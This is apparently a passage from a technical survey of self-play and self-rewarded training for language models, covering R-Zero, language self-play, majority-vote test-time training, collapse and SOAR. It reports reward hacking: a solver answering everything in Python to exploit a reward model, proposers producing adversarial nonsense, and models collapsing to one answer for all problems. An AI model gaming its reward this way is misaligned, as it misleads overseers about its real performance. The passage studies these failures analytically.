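R-Zero makes two copies of one language model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them in turn. The proposer writes mathematics problems, and the current solver answers each one ten times. If p̂ is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the proposer earns

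r = max(0, 1 − 2|p̂ − 1/2| − repetition penalty)

Each problem's penalty is the share of the current batch that has similar wording. If a quarter of the batch are near-copies of one another, each loses 0.25.

After a few training steps, the proposer writes 8,000 problems. The solver answers each one ten times, and the admission filter keeps the problems on which between three and seven answers agree. This removes problems that are too easy and those on which hardly any answers agree, which are often ambiguous or impossible. The solver then trains on the remaining problems, with the most common answer as the label, and the cycle begins again.

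Suppose Absolute Zero's proposer writes a program that multiplies two numbers, with 17 and 24 as input. Three of the solver's eight attempts give 408 and five give 398. The executor returns 408, so the pass rate is 3/8 and the proposer earns 1 − 3/8 = 0.625. In R-Zero, the same eight answers give a majority share of 5/8, so the proposer earns 1 − 2|5/8 − 1/2| = 0.75 before any penalty. R-Zero trains its solver to answer 398 because that is the majority answer, while Absolute Zero trains its solver to answer 408.

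Even so, R-Zero improved scores on real mathematics tests. The middle column shows the results when the solver trained on problems from an untrained proposer.

| Starting model | Before training | Untrained proposer | R-Zero, third iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 44.4 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

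The last two columns differ in both the number of iterations and the proposer. After a single iteration, training the proposer added 3.7 points for Qwen3-4B, 1.5 for Qwen3-8B and less than one for the OctoThinker models.

Huang and colleagues checked the labels against GPT-4o's answers, which they treated as correct. On samples of 200 problems, the labels' accuracy fell from 79% in the first iteration to 63% in the third. The first iteration's solver also scored lower on later problems, at 47% compared with 59% on earlier ones. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the problems were getting harder. Ambiguous problems could produce the same drop, because the solver and GPT-4o might read them differently.

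A second check, with Google's Gemini as the judge, found lower accuracy and continued for one more iteration:

| Iteration | Label accuracy, two models | Test score, two models | Label accuracy, one shared model | Test score, one shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

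When separate models wrote and solved the problems, the test score rose for three iterations while the labels got worse, and then fell. The score fell from the second iteration on when one model did both. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but the executor supplies the labels, so overconfidence cannot cause a wrong answer to be labeled correct.

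Wrong labels do not fully explain the decline. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to get worse when about 71% of its labels were still correct, while the 4B model kept improving with fewer than half correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that loss of variety may also contribute.

R-Zero can also prepare a model for training on human labels. The 4B model trained on labelled problems after R-Zero scored 2.35 points higher than a model trained on the labels alone.

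### Rewarding the proposer for failure

For a request such as "explain how a Montessori classroom works", there is neither an executor nor a single answer to vote on. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, graded responses with a reward model, a separate network that learned from preference data to score replies. The solver earns this score, and the proposer earns minus the solver's average:

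R_proposer = −V(q), where V(q) is the average score of the solver's replies to request q

This is a zero-sum game like chess, but unlike in chess, nothing guarantees that the problem makes sense. If the grader were the calculator from the multiplication example, the proposer would score −3/8 for 17 × 24 and 0, the maximum, for a question that no one could answer. The researchers limited this flaw with a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

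The penalty was not always enough, and in some runs the game broke down into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not code was useful. The reward model was outside the system, but its scores were imperfect, and the solver exploited the errors.

To fix this, they had a frozen copy of the starting model rate each exchange on seven criteria, including whether the request was clear and whether the reply was helpful. Both players received this rating as an additional reward, so the proposer no longer gained by being unintelligible. They report that training could then continue effectively indefinitely.

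Kuba and colleagues tested the methods on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a different reward model, using GPT-4o to compare each trained model's replies with the original model's. Self-play won 40.6% of the comparisons with the quality score and 40.1% without it, while ordinary reinforcement learning on Alpaca, an existing set of training instructions, won 40.9%. Ties were possible, so a model no better than the original would win about a third. Self-play therefore nearly matched training on existing instructions. The quality score made almost no difference in this experiment, but it prevented the breakdowns seen in other runs.

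### Self-play from random weights

All these language models had learned from human text before self-play began, so it is hard to tell whether self-play taught them new abilities or drew out ones they already had. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) removed that problem by starting two small networks from random weights.

One network, the generator, writes programs in a minimal language that can in principle express any computation. Every string of symbols is a valid program, so an admission filter would have nothing to reject. A simulated machine runs each program on random numbers and produces a sequence of bytes. The other network, the learner, trains to predict each byte from the ones before it.

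The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for sequences that the learner found hard to predict. But a program can make any sequence harder by adding random bytes, which is the noisy-television problem again. They instead used a reward related to learning progress. For program i in training round e, it is

rᵢ = |⟨∇L(yᵢ; θₑ), Pₑ ⊙ (θₚ − θₑ)⟩|, with p = ⌊e/2⌋

Here yᵢ is the program's output, and L is the learner's average prediction error on it. The gradient ∇L measures how that error changes with each of the learner's weights. θₑ is the learner's current weights, and θₚ is its weights from halfway through its training so far. Pₑ rescales each weight's change by lr/(√v̂ₑ + ε), as the training algorithm does, where lr is the learning rate and v̂ₑ is a running average of squared gradients. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, and the angle brackets mean doing the same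 and then summing the results.

Without Pₑ and the absolute value, this is approximately the learner's error on the sequence with its old weights minus its error now. Ignoring Pₑ, suppose the learner has two weights, and since the halfway point the first has fallen by 0.1 and the second has not changed. A sequence with gradient (2, 0) scores 0.2 because the learner's error on it depends on the weight that has been changing. A sequence with gradient (0, 2) scores 0, as does one that the learner already predicts perfectly, whose gradient is (0, 0). Random bytes produce large gradients, but these should not consistently match the direction in which the learner's weights have been moving.

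The generator also practises on earlier programs and on slightly altered versions of successful ones. To keep these varied, the researchers used a method like MAP-Elites, with a grid of up to 36 cells that groups programs by loop nesting depth and length.

Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on real data that neither network had trained on. The table shows the error in bits per byte for learners with one million parameters. Assigning equal probability to all 256 possible bytes would give an error of 8 bits per byte.

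| Generator's reward | Web text | C code | DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5.34 | 4.16 | 2.29 |
| Without the absolute value | 5.06 | 4.10 | 2.45 |
| Shuffled among programs | 5.96 | 4.79 | 2.50 |
| Weight change over the last step only | 6.39 | 4.95 | 3.22 |
| Realised progress: error before a training step minus error after it | 7.40 | 6.37 | 3.57 |
| No generator, random programs | 7.75 | 7.92 | 3.02 |
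| Sign reversed | 10.62 | 10.60 | 8.37 |

The learner clearly acquired something that transfers, but part of it is simple. The DNA file uses only eight symbols, upper- and lower-case versions of four letters, so learning the alphabet alone is enough to encode it at 3 bits per symbol. Learning that upper and lower case come in long runs would bring this close to 2 bits, without any knowledge of genetics. The learner's result, 2.29 bits, falls between the two.

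Better evidence of general skill comes from tasks where the learner had to work out a rule from examples without further training. After enough examples, it reversed strings and looked up values in a list with almost 100% accuracy. The generator had also discovered programs for Fibonacci and geometric sequences by round 512, whereas the researchers found neither among 164 million random programs.

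Rewarding realised progress gave a much worse result than the gradient-based reward, which fits the earlier point that differences between two error readings are noisy. But the figure of 7.40 overstates the gap. Runs rewarded for realised progress varied greatly, the researchers excluded one that stopped early, and the reported average includes others that went badly wrong. It is also unclear whether taking the absolute value helps, since removing it improved prediction of text and code but worsened prediction of DNA.

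In the shuffled row, each program receives another program's reward, so the reward no longer indicates which programs are useful. The error on text was still 5.96, compared with 7.75 for random programs. About three quarters of the improvement on text therefore did not depend on rewarding the right programs. Some of that improvement probably came from the varied collection of altered programs, which would contain more nested loops than random strings do.

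Larger learners, still with fewer than 25 million parameters, kept improving on real data as the researchers used more computing power for self-play. They improved much faster than learners given random programs. Learners given sequences from hand-designed grammars did better than the self-play learners on text and code but worse on images, music and speech. Self-play also shortened later training on real data. On a set of sound recordings, a learner that began with self-play converged after 320 million tokens instead of 496 million, not counting self-play, but it had lost most of its advantage in accuracy by the end.

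Cowsik and colleagues argue that self-play can teach patterns common to many kinds of data, but not facts about the world. For example, a model could not learn the capital of France from any amount of practice on generated programs.

### Where the outside enters each system

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, classify training methods by where the rewards come from and where the tasks come from. Separating the acceptance of tasks from their choice shows more of the differences:

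| System | Choosing tasks | Accepting tasks | Grading answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Own play | Outside: rules allow only legal moves | Outside: rules determine the winner |
| Alice and Bob | Extra time Bob needs | Alice does the task first | Whether Bob reaches the target state |
| Absolute Zero | Partly outside: solver's own pass rate, as graded by the executor | Outside: executor | Outside: executor |
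| R-Zero | Solver's disagreement with itself | Three to seven matching answers in ten | Majority vote |
| Language Self-Play | Partly outside: low score from the reward model, plus own quality score | No filter | Partly outside: reward model, plus own quality score |
| Self-Play Pretraining | Match with the learner's recent changes | No filter | Outside: bytes from the simulated machine |

The fourth point is deciding which version to keep. None of these systems has a test like AlphaGo Zero's 55% rule, so training continues from the latest weights. Researchers can still bring in outside information here. R-Zero's decline after the third iteration showed up on human-written tests, and using those tests to decide when to stop would add an external anchor. Cowsik and colleagues used prediction error on real text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, so those two results depend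 partly on real data, even though neither network trained on it.

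## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

R-Zero trains its solver on majority-vote answers to problems that its own proposer wrote, so its eventual decline could have come from the answers or from the problems. Other experiments have used the same kind of reward on fixed sets of human-written problems, without giving the model the answers, so they show more clearly what the reward does by itself.

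### Rewards for certainty and for agreement

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each one, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses these probabilities as the only reward, through a measure called self-certainty:

r(x, y) = (1/|y|) Σₜ KL(U ‖ πₜ)

Here x is the problem, y is a response of |y| tokens, πₜ is the model's probabilities for token t, and U gives every token the same probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also used to define information gain. In a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities score 0, (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) scores 0.43, and (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) scores 2.08. The reward rises as the model puts more probability on one token, whichever token that is.

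Agreement rewards compare whole answers instead. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, had a model attempt each problem 64 times and rewarded the attempts by majority vote:

r(x, y) = 1 if y ends in the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

They call this test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the problems of the test itself before taking it.

These two rewards are intrinsic, like curiosity, but they favour certainty rather than uncertainty. They are therefore more likely to lead to something like Schmidhuber's dark room than to trap an agent in front of a noisy television, as curiosity can.

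The gains from voting were large. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
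| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

One might expect the original model's majority vote to set a ceiling, since it supplies the first labels. However, He and colleagues report that single attempts by the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right 68.1% of the time, while a vote among 1,024 attempts by the untrained model was right only 50.8% of the time. (They label this comparison AIME 2024, but the trained score is the one that Zuo and colleagues give for AMC.)

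### Why the most common answer takes over

In March 2026 He and colleagues published a theory of what these rewards do, which they call sharpening. They assume that in each round, training tries to maximise

E[r] − β KL(π ‖ πₖ)

where πₖ is the model at the start of round k, π is the updated model, and β sets the penalty for moving away from πₖ. The best π multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Since the majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0, the probability p of the majority answer becomes

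p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This is the same as multiplying the odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). With β = 1, the odds grow by a factor of 2.72 each round. Suppose the most common answer to a problem starts with a probability of 0.40, and training reaches the optimum every time:

| Round | Odds of the majority answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 4.93 | 0.83 |
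| 3 | 13.4 | 0.93 |

The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right. The model's accuracy on this problem rises to 0.93 if the answer is right and is at most 0.07 if it is wrong.

The growth continues because the penalty compares each new model with the previous one. If it always compared the new model with the original, the probability would stay at 0.64.

Real training makes only a partial step toward the optimum in each round. He and colleagues prove that p still converges to 1 under two assumptions:

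- Majority stability: the same answer wins the vote in every round.
- Effective learning: every update raises the probability of that answer. The proof needs slightly more than this, namely that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum. Otherwise p could keep rising but level off at, say, 0.7.

The proof shows that the gap, 1 − p, shrinks to zero. An update that reaches the optimum divides the gap by 1 + (e^(1/β) − 1)p, a factor that approaches e^(1/β) as p approaches 1. In the example, the gap shrinks from 0.60 to 0.36, 0.17 and 0.07. Partial updates shrink the gap more slowly, but once p is large, each one still shrinks it by at least a fixed proportion, so it still goes to zero.

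He and colleagues checked the assumptions by training on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 attempts per round. In one case, the majority answer's share rose from 12.7% to 99.8% in 50 steps, and the majority answer never changed. For most other certainty rewards, they only sketch a proof, and they say self-certainty needs a separate analysis. Their claim that all intrinsic rewards of this kind sharpen the model therefore rests partly on experiments.

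Adding attempts to the vote does not correct a wrong majority. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the vote's error into sampling noise, which shrinks with more attempts, and a wrong underlying majority, which does not. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 40% of the time. A vote among nine attempts gives the wrong label 73% of the time, and a vote among 101 gives it 98% of the time. Without outside information, the model generally can't distinguish this case from one in which its majority is right.

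### Early gains and later decline

In their main experiment, He et al. trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. They rewarded it for matching the majority answer among eight attempts in one run, and for matching the true answer in another. On three competition tests, the majority-vote run matched or beat the true-answer run early in training, but its scores then fell while its reward kept rising.

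Training collapsed sooner with more attempts per problem. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 attempts and within 220 with 16, but remained stable for one full pass through the problems with eight or fewer. More attempts make the vote less noisy, so sampling noise was probably not the main cause of collapse.

Adding a penalty for moving away from the reference model delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. This was a weak test, because the penalty's weight, β, was only 0.005. At that value, according to the paper's formula, one round could multiply the odds by e^200, so the penalty barely constrained the model. The default runs had no such penalty, so the theorem describes an idealised version of the actual training.

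Even with the most stable combination of settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. He and colleagues suggest that the limit is fundamental, not a matter of engineering. This run supports their view for one small model and one set of problems.

They also compared five intrinsic rewards, which failed in three ways:

- Majority voting and self-certainty declined gradually. Neither collapsed within one pass through the problems.
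- Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short. That probability is a product over tokens, so ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each score 0.35, while a hundred score less than 0.0001.
- Two rewards for low entropy, averaged over tokens, led to repetition. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the model can predict its next appearance almost with certainty, so repeating it raises the average.

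Self-certainty was unusually stable in these tests but brought little improvement. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) warns that it can also reduce a model's entropy too much, and proposes using the signal selectively.

In a further experiment, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with one of the low-entropy rewards. They tracked the answer the model gave when it always picked the most probable next token. For 22 problems, this answer stayed right or stayed wrong while the model became more certain. The answer changed from wrong to right for two problems and from right to wrong for one.

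### One answer for every problem

Sharpening alone does not explain collapse. If every problem kept its initial majority answer, the model's accuracy would settle at the accuracy of the initial vote, which is usually higher than that of a single attempt. Accuracy can fall below this level only if the model loses correct majority answers, and can rise above it, as it did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, only if the model gains new ones. Majority answers most likely change because training on one problem affects the answers to others.

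In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote among its own responses. On two sets, its best test scores matched those from training on true answers. On the third, DAPO, it reached about 75% of the score from training on true answers after 400 to 600 steps, and then its performance collapsed. Its responses became nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem.

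A model that answers "1" to everything earns the highest possible reward, because every vote is unanimous. Shafayat and colleagues argue that training will tend toward this solution when it is easier to learn than the mathematics.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) develops the same idea. It notes that the sharpening theory treats each problem separately, and it attributes collapse to a direction of change that many problems share. Removing this direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. Collapse was also worse with more training problems and with a less certain starting model. In a neural network, however, correcting the overall imbalance among answers was not enough, because the instability moved to another shared pattern.

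Wrong labels also contribute to collapse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared ordinary majority-vote training with a version that left out every wrong label, and the second version stayed stable. Finding the wrong labels required the true answers, so a model can't use this method without outside help.

One of the three remedies Shafayat and colleagues tried was to train on fixed labels from the original model. This made training much more stable, with similar test scores, presumably because giving one answer to everything no longer earns full reward. Another was to train on only the easiest third of the problems, which prevented collapse for three full passes. Choosing these problems by the size of the majority among the model's answers worked, so this remedy does not need true answers.

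The third remedy was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. One percent of the DAPO dataset was enough. The researchers therefore used an external anchor to choose which version of the model to keep. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead adds an external anchor to grading, using an outside tool to check answers so that a popular wrong answer does not keep gaining votes.

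An outside grader does not always help. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), three separately trained models scored Qwen3-1.7B-Base's reasoning, and all three runs collapsed to an accuracy of 2.2% or less within 40 steps. The paper's own method, outcome masking, uses no extra grader and raised accuracy from 53.0% to 64.4%. The final version still scored 63.7%. This result is evidence that collapse is not inevitable, though a longer run might still have collapsed.

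### Why small sets of problems are safer

He et al. trained the same model on between 32 and 16,384 problems from DAPO, for 600 steps each time. Training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, and the runs with 32 problems never collapsed while those with 512 always did. Training on the 40 problems of the AMC 2023 test was also stable, and it improved scores on that test and AIME 2024.

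They suggest that the model learns a small set of problems through local changes that leave its general behaviour intact. After 600 steps, a model trained on 32 problems had moved about half as far from the original as one trained on 512. Shafayat and colleagues explain the stability of test-time training more simply. Once all attempts at a problem agree, the update is zero, so training on a few problems soon stops changing the model. The measured distances fit both explanations.

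Wrong labels did less harm when the training set was small. He et al. chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 training steps, the majority answer was still wrong on every problem, yet scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had risen by a few percentage points. Wang et al. note that earlier work also found gains from spurious rewards, so the improvement may not have come from the labels.

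In a related test, training on any one of six wrongly answered problems led the model to answer two other problems correctly. These were the two that had changed from wrong to right in the single-problem experiment. The model's most confident attempts at them were already mostly correct, so greater certainty was likely to help. The test shows that sharpening can spread from one problem to another, but it provides little evidence of how often this would help on randomly chosen problems.

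### Using collapse to choose a model

He and colleagues also found a use for collapse. They define the collapse step as the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of attempts for which the majority vote and the true answer give the same reward. Reward accuracy can fall this low only if the model agrees with itself almost completely and is wrong almost every time.

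For seven models, they compared the collapse step with the gain on AIME 2024 from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers. They also measured how much higher each model's pass@256 was than its pass@1 before any training, a common way to estimate how much a model could improve. He and colleagues give these figures:

| Model | Collapse step | Gain from training on true answers (points) | pass@256 minus pass@1 (points) |
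|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.42 | 6.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.01 | 3.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 3.96 | 30.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 3.96 | 20.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.67 | 60.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.08 | 36.67 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.08 | 56.67 |

Ranking the models by collapse step gives the same order as ranking them by gain, apart from one tie, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The pass@k difference also correlates well with the gains, at about 0.85. Seven models are too few to establish that the collapse step is better, and five of them belong to the Qwen family.

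The link probably exists because both kinds of training depend on how often a model's attempts are already right. A model whose majority answers are often correct can train on its own votes for longer before they mislead it, and it also earns more reward when trained on true answers.

Measuring the collapse step for all seven models took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for ordinary training. The lower figure depends on faster settings, under which the three earliest collapses came between steps 14 and 22, so the measure hardly distinguished those models. He and colleagues also say that the measure needs no true answers, but reward accuracy, as they define it, requires them. Someone without true answers would have to detect collapse another way, such as by a sudden jump in agreement.

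### A model that checks its own answers

He et al. argue that rewards from outside the model offer a better route to continued improvement. They tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model first wrote an expression. Given a second prompt, the same model then judged whether the expression used the right numbers and reached the target, and its verdict became the reward.

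Rewarding the model for expressions it judged correct worked much better than a low-entropy reward for both Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base. At around step 200, the model's verdicts became less accurate as it found expressions that it wrongly approved. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct expressions kept rising. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two checking prompts, while the base model succeeded with only one.

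He and colleagues count this as an external reward because checking a Countdown answer is easier than finding one. Under the hidden-outside test it is intrinsic, since no outside program, such as a calculator, decided the reward. The result therefore suggests that an intrinsic reward can work well when a model checks answers more reliably than it produces them, but it is not direct evidence for external rewards. The runs also lasted only about 600 steps, whereas the most stable majority-vote run collapsed after about 1,000.

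### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and from models with eight billion parameters or fewer, although Zuo and colleagues trained one with 32 billion. The effect of size is unclear even within this range. In one comparison by He and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B lasted longer than Qwen3-4B, but Qwen3-8B lasted longest in the table above.

Earlier training seems to matter more than size. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on worked reasoning kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout a run, while Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by about step 200. Today's best models have had far more of this training, so they might train much longer on the same problems before collapsing.

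Using a stronger model would not remove the underlying limit, because the sharpening formula contains no term for size or skill. A stronger model's most common answer will be right for more of the problems in DAPO, but those problems already have known answers. Majority-vote training would be most useful on problems that nobody has solved, where even a strong model's most common answer may be wrong.

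## Does it help to tie the problem generator to a set of real hard problems?

A model learns nothing from attempting a problem it never solves. A language model can write easier problems that would help, but it needs a way to tell which ones lead toward the hard problem. A reward for learnability doesn't provide one, because it depends only on the solver's pass rate on the easier problems.

Three systems from 2026 tie the proposer to a set of real hard problems. SOAR (Sundaram and colleagues, 2026), designed for mathematics, bases the proposer's reward on progress on those problems but never shows them to the proposer. In *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) and *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the proposer sees the hard problems but is not directly rewarded for progress on them.

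### Rewarding the proposer for the solver's progress

SOAR starts with two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one as proposer and one as solver. Sundaram and colleagues first collected problems that this model had failed in all 128 attempts. They found 719 among 5,000 problems from the MATH collection and 1,428 among 4,768 from HARP, another collection of competition problems. They used half of each group for training and the other half for testing.

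Training consists of two nested loops. The outer loop trains the proposer, and each round of it contains many short runs of the inner loop, which trains the solver:

1. The proposer writes four sets of 64 problems, with an answer to each. Its instructions are always the same and include no hard problems.
2. For each set X, the program trains a copy of the current solver on X for ten steps. It does this four times, because a single short run depends heavily on luck.
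3. The trained copies attempt 64 hard problems drawn from the training half. The reward for the set is the average of R(X) = Acc(solver after training on X) − Acc(solver before), where Acc is the share of those 64 problems solved.
4. Every problem in a set receives the set's reward. The program updates the proposer by comparing each set with the average of the other three, then discards the trained solvers.
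5. If the average reward over the last three rounds exceeds 0.01, the program keeps a solver trained on the best set. Later rewards measure improvement over this new solver.

Suppose the four sets change the number of hard problems the solver gets right, out of 64, by +2, +1, 0 and −1. Each set's score is its change minus the average change for the other three, so the scores are +2, +2/3, −2/3 and −2. The proposer then becomes more likely to write problems like those in the first two sets.

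The system uses the outside signal to choose tasks and to decide which solver to keep, but not to grade practice answers. The solver earns its reward by matching the proposer's answer, which may be wrong, and the admission filter checks only the format.

Sundaram and colleagues call the question sets that led to a new solver "promotion questions". Each run produced 128 to 256 of these questions. The researchers trained a fresh solver on them and the hard training problems, then measured its pass@32 on the hard test problems. They did the same with practice problems from other sources, and added a third test set from OlympiadBench, which no proposer had trained on. Where the table gives two figures for OlympiadBench, the first is for proposers trained on MATH and the second for those trained on HARP.

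| Practice added to the hard problems | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| 128 questions from proposers rewarded for difficulty | 14.1 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| 128 questions from SOAR's proposers | 19.1 | 11.2 | 9.0, 11.1 |
| SOAR's promotion questions | 18.9 | 12.3 | 10.6, 12.0 |
| 128 human-written questions from MATH | 21.8 | 11.9 | 14.6 |

The promotion questions raised pass@32 on MATH by 9.3 points over direct training on the hard problems. Making four times as many attempts at each hard problem raised it by only 2.8 points, so more sampling alone does not explain SOAR's gain. The solver's success rate on a single attempt remained low, rising from 0.5% to 1.7%.

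Before any training, the model had a pass@32 of 7.5% on the hard MATH problems, although it had failed each of them 128 times. Sundaram and colleagues explain that a model can easily fail 128 times on a problem it occasionally solves. For example, a model that solves a problem once in 400 attempts has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row and about an 8% chance of succeeding within 32 new attempts. SOAR therefore made rare successes more common, which is a weaker result than solving problems that were out of reach.

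The promotion questions came only from runs that had replaced the solver several times, which could have inflated the result. The row for SOAR's proposers is a useful check because it covers four proposers for each collection, at a range of stages. Its MATH score is just as high.

The bottom row shows that 128 ordinary human-written problems helped more than anything SOAR produced on two of the three test sets, which limits the method's practical value. SOAR is therefore most useful where easier problems are unavailable, which is rare in school mathematics. It is still striking that a model could write useful practice for problems it almost never solved. Training the proposer did not make it better at solving the hard problems, so the two abilities are at least partly separate.

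### What a reward for difficulty produces

The proposers in the second row went through the same procedure with a different reward. The solver attempted each problem 32 times, and the proposer earned 1 − p, where p is the share of attempts that matched the proposer's own answer. It earned nothing if no attempt matched. Sundaram and colleagues call this reward learnability, but it is the formula Absolute Zero uses, so the experiment doesn't show how a proposer rewarded by p(1 − p) would have done.

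One of the three proposers rewarded for difficulty collapsed, and solvers trained on its questions made little or no progress on any of the three test sets. Some of the others wrote highly effective questions. SOAR's eight proposers all gave fairly consistent results. This is weak evidence that the difficulty reward is riskier, because if one of the eleven proposers failed at random, it would be one rewarded for difficulty 27% of the time.

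The difference in variety is clearer. Sundaram and colleagues measured it with the Vendi score, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng introduced in 2022. For n questions, one first builds an n × n table of the similarity between every pair, with 1 for identical questions and 0 for unrelated ones. The score is

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table after dividing every entry by n. They add up to 1, and each represents the weight of one independent theme in the set. The score can be read as the effective number of different questions. If all 128 questions are the same, it is 1, and if they are all unrelated, it is 128. If half are copies of one question and half are copies of another, unrelated one, there are two eigenvalues of 1/2 and the score is 2. With a split of 96 to 32, the score falls to 1.75.

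Samples of 128 questions from the untrained model scored 34.9. SOAR's proposers scored 32.0 after training on MATH and 34.7 after training on HARP, but the proposers rewarded for difficulty scored only 10.8. Their reward climbed smoothly during training while the variety of their questions fell. The reward for difficulty doesn't discourage a proposer from repeating a kind of question that earns a high reward. In SOAR, a set of 64 near-copies would probably teach the solver less than a varied set, so SOAR's reward indirectly discourages repetition.

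SOAR's questions were useful even though most of their answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 64.6% of the promotion questions to be well posed, but only 32.8% to have fully correct answers. One question asked for the value of x in "f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x − 1)" without giving a value for f(x), and supplied the answer 2. Questions from the proposers rewarded for difficulty had correct answers 55.5% of the time, presumably because those proposers received no reward unless the solver reached the same answer at least once.

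Sundaram and colleagues conclude that, for a stuck solver, a question's structure matters more than whether its answer is correct. This is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that training on 32 wrongly labelled problems could still raise test scores. But the proposers' questions also differed in variety and in how often they were ambiguous, so the comparison doesn't isolate correctness. A direct test would be to correct the answers to the same questions and train again. The solver also earned a small reward for putting any answer in the required format, so it could learn something even from a question with a wrong answer.

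### Showing the hard problems to the proposer

GASP and self-guided self-play avoid the inner loop by putting the hard problems in the proposer's prompt. GASP builds on Absolute Zero and trains Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write programs. Its targets come from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. Jana and colleagues began with 601 older problems and kept the 146 that the model failed 100 times out of 100, before training and at every saved stage of three reinforcement learning runs. They also removed any that a published Absolute Zero model or one further training run could solve.

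The proposer reads a target and writes an easier variant, called a lemma. The program accepts the lemma if the solver's pass rate p is between 0.3 and 0.7. The proposer then writes a harder variant of the lemma, called a lift, which needs a pass rate between 0.1 and 0.5. Jana and colleagues hide the target at this second stage so that the proposer builds on what the solver can already do instead of copying the target's surface details. Within these bands, the rewards are

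r_lemma = [4p(1 − p)]⁵

r_lift = 10p[(1 − p)/0.9]⁹

A proposal outside its band earns −0.5. The lemma reward is 1 at a pass rate of 0.5 and falls to 0.42 at 0.3. The lift reward is 1 at a pass rate of 0.1 and falls to 0.31 at 0.3 and 0.03 at 0.5. Neither formula measures progress on the target, and the target influences training only through what the proposer reads.

In one example, the target asks how far a man in iron armour can walk on a grid before a magnet stops him. The proposer's lemma asks for the largest connected open area in a maze, which requires a similar kind of search. Its lift allows diagonal connections, which the target doesn't have. Jana and colleagues acknowledge that the model often makes a problem harder by adding a condition, and that nothing checks whether the new problem leads back toward the target.

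Bailey and colleagues address this with a third role. Their system proves theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. Copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B serve as solver, proposer and "Guide". The proposer reads an unsolved theorem and writes a simpler, related one. The solver attempts both eight times, Lean checks the proofs, and the proposer earns
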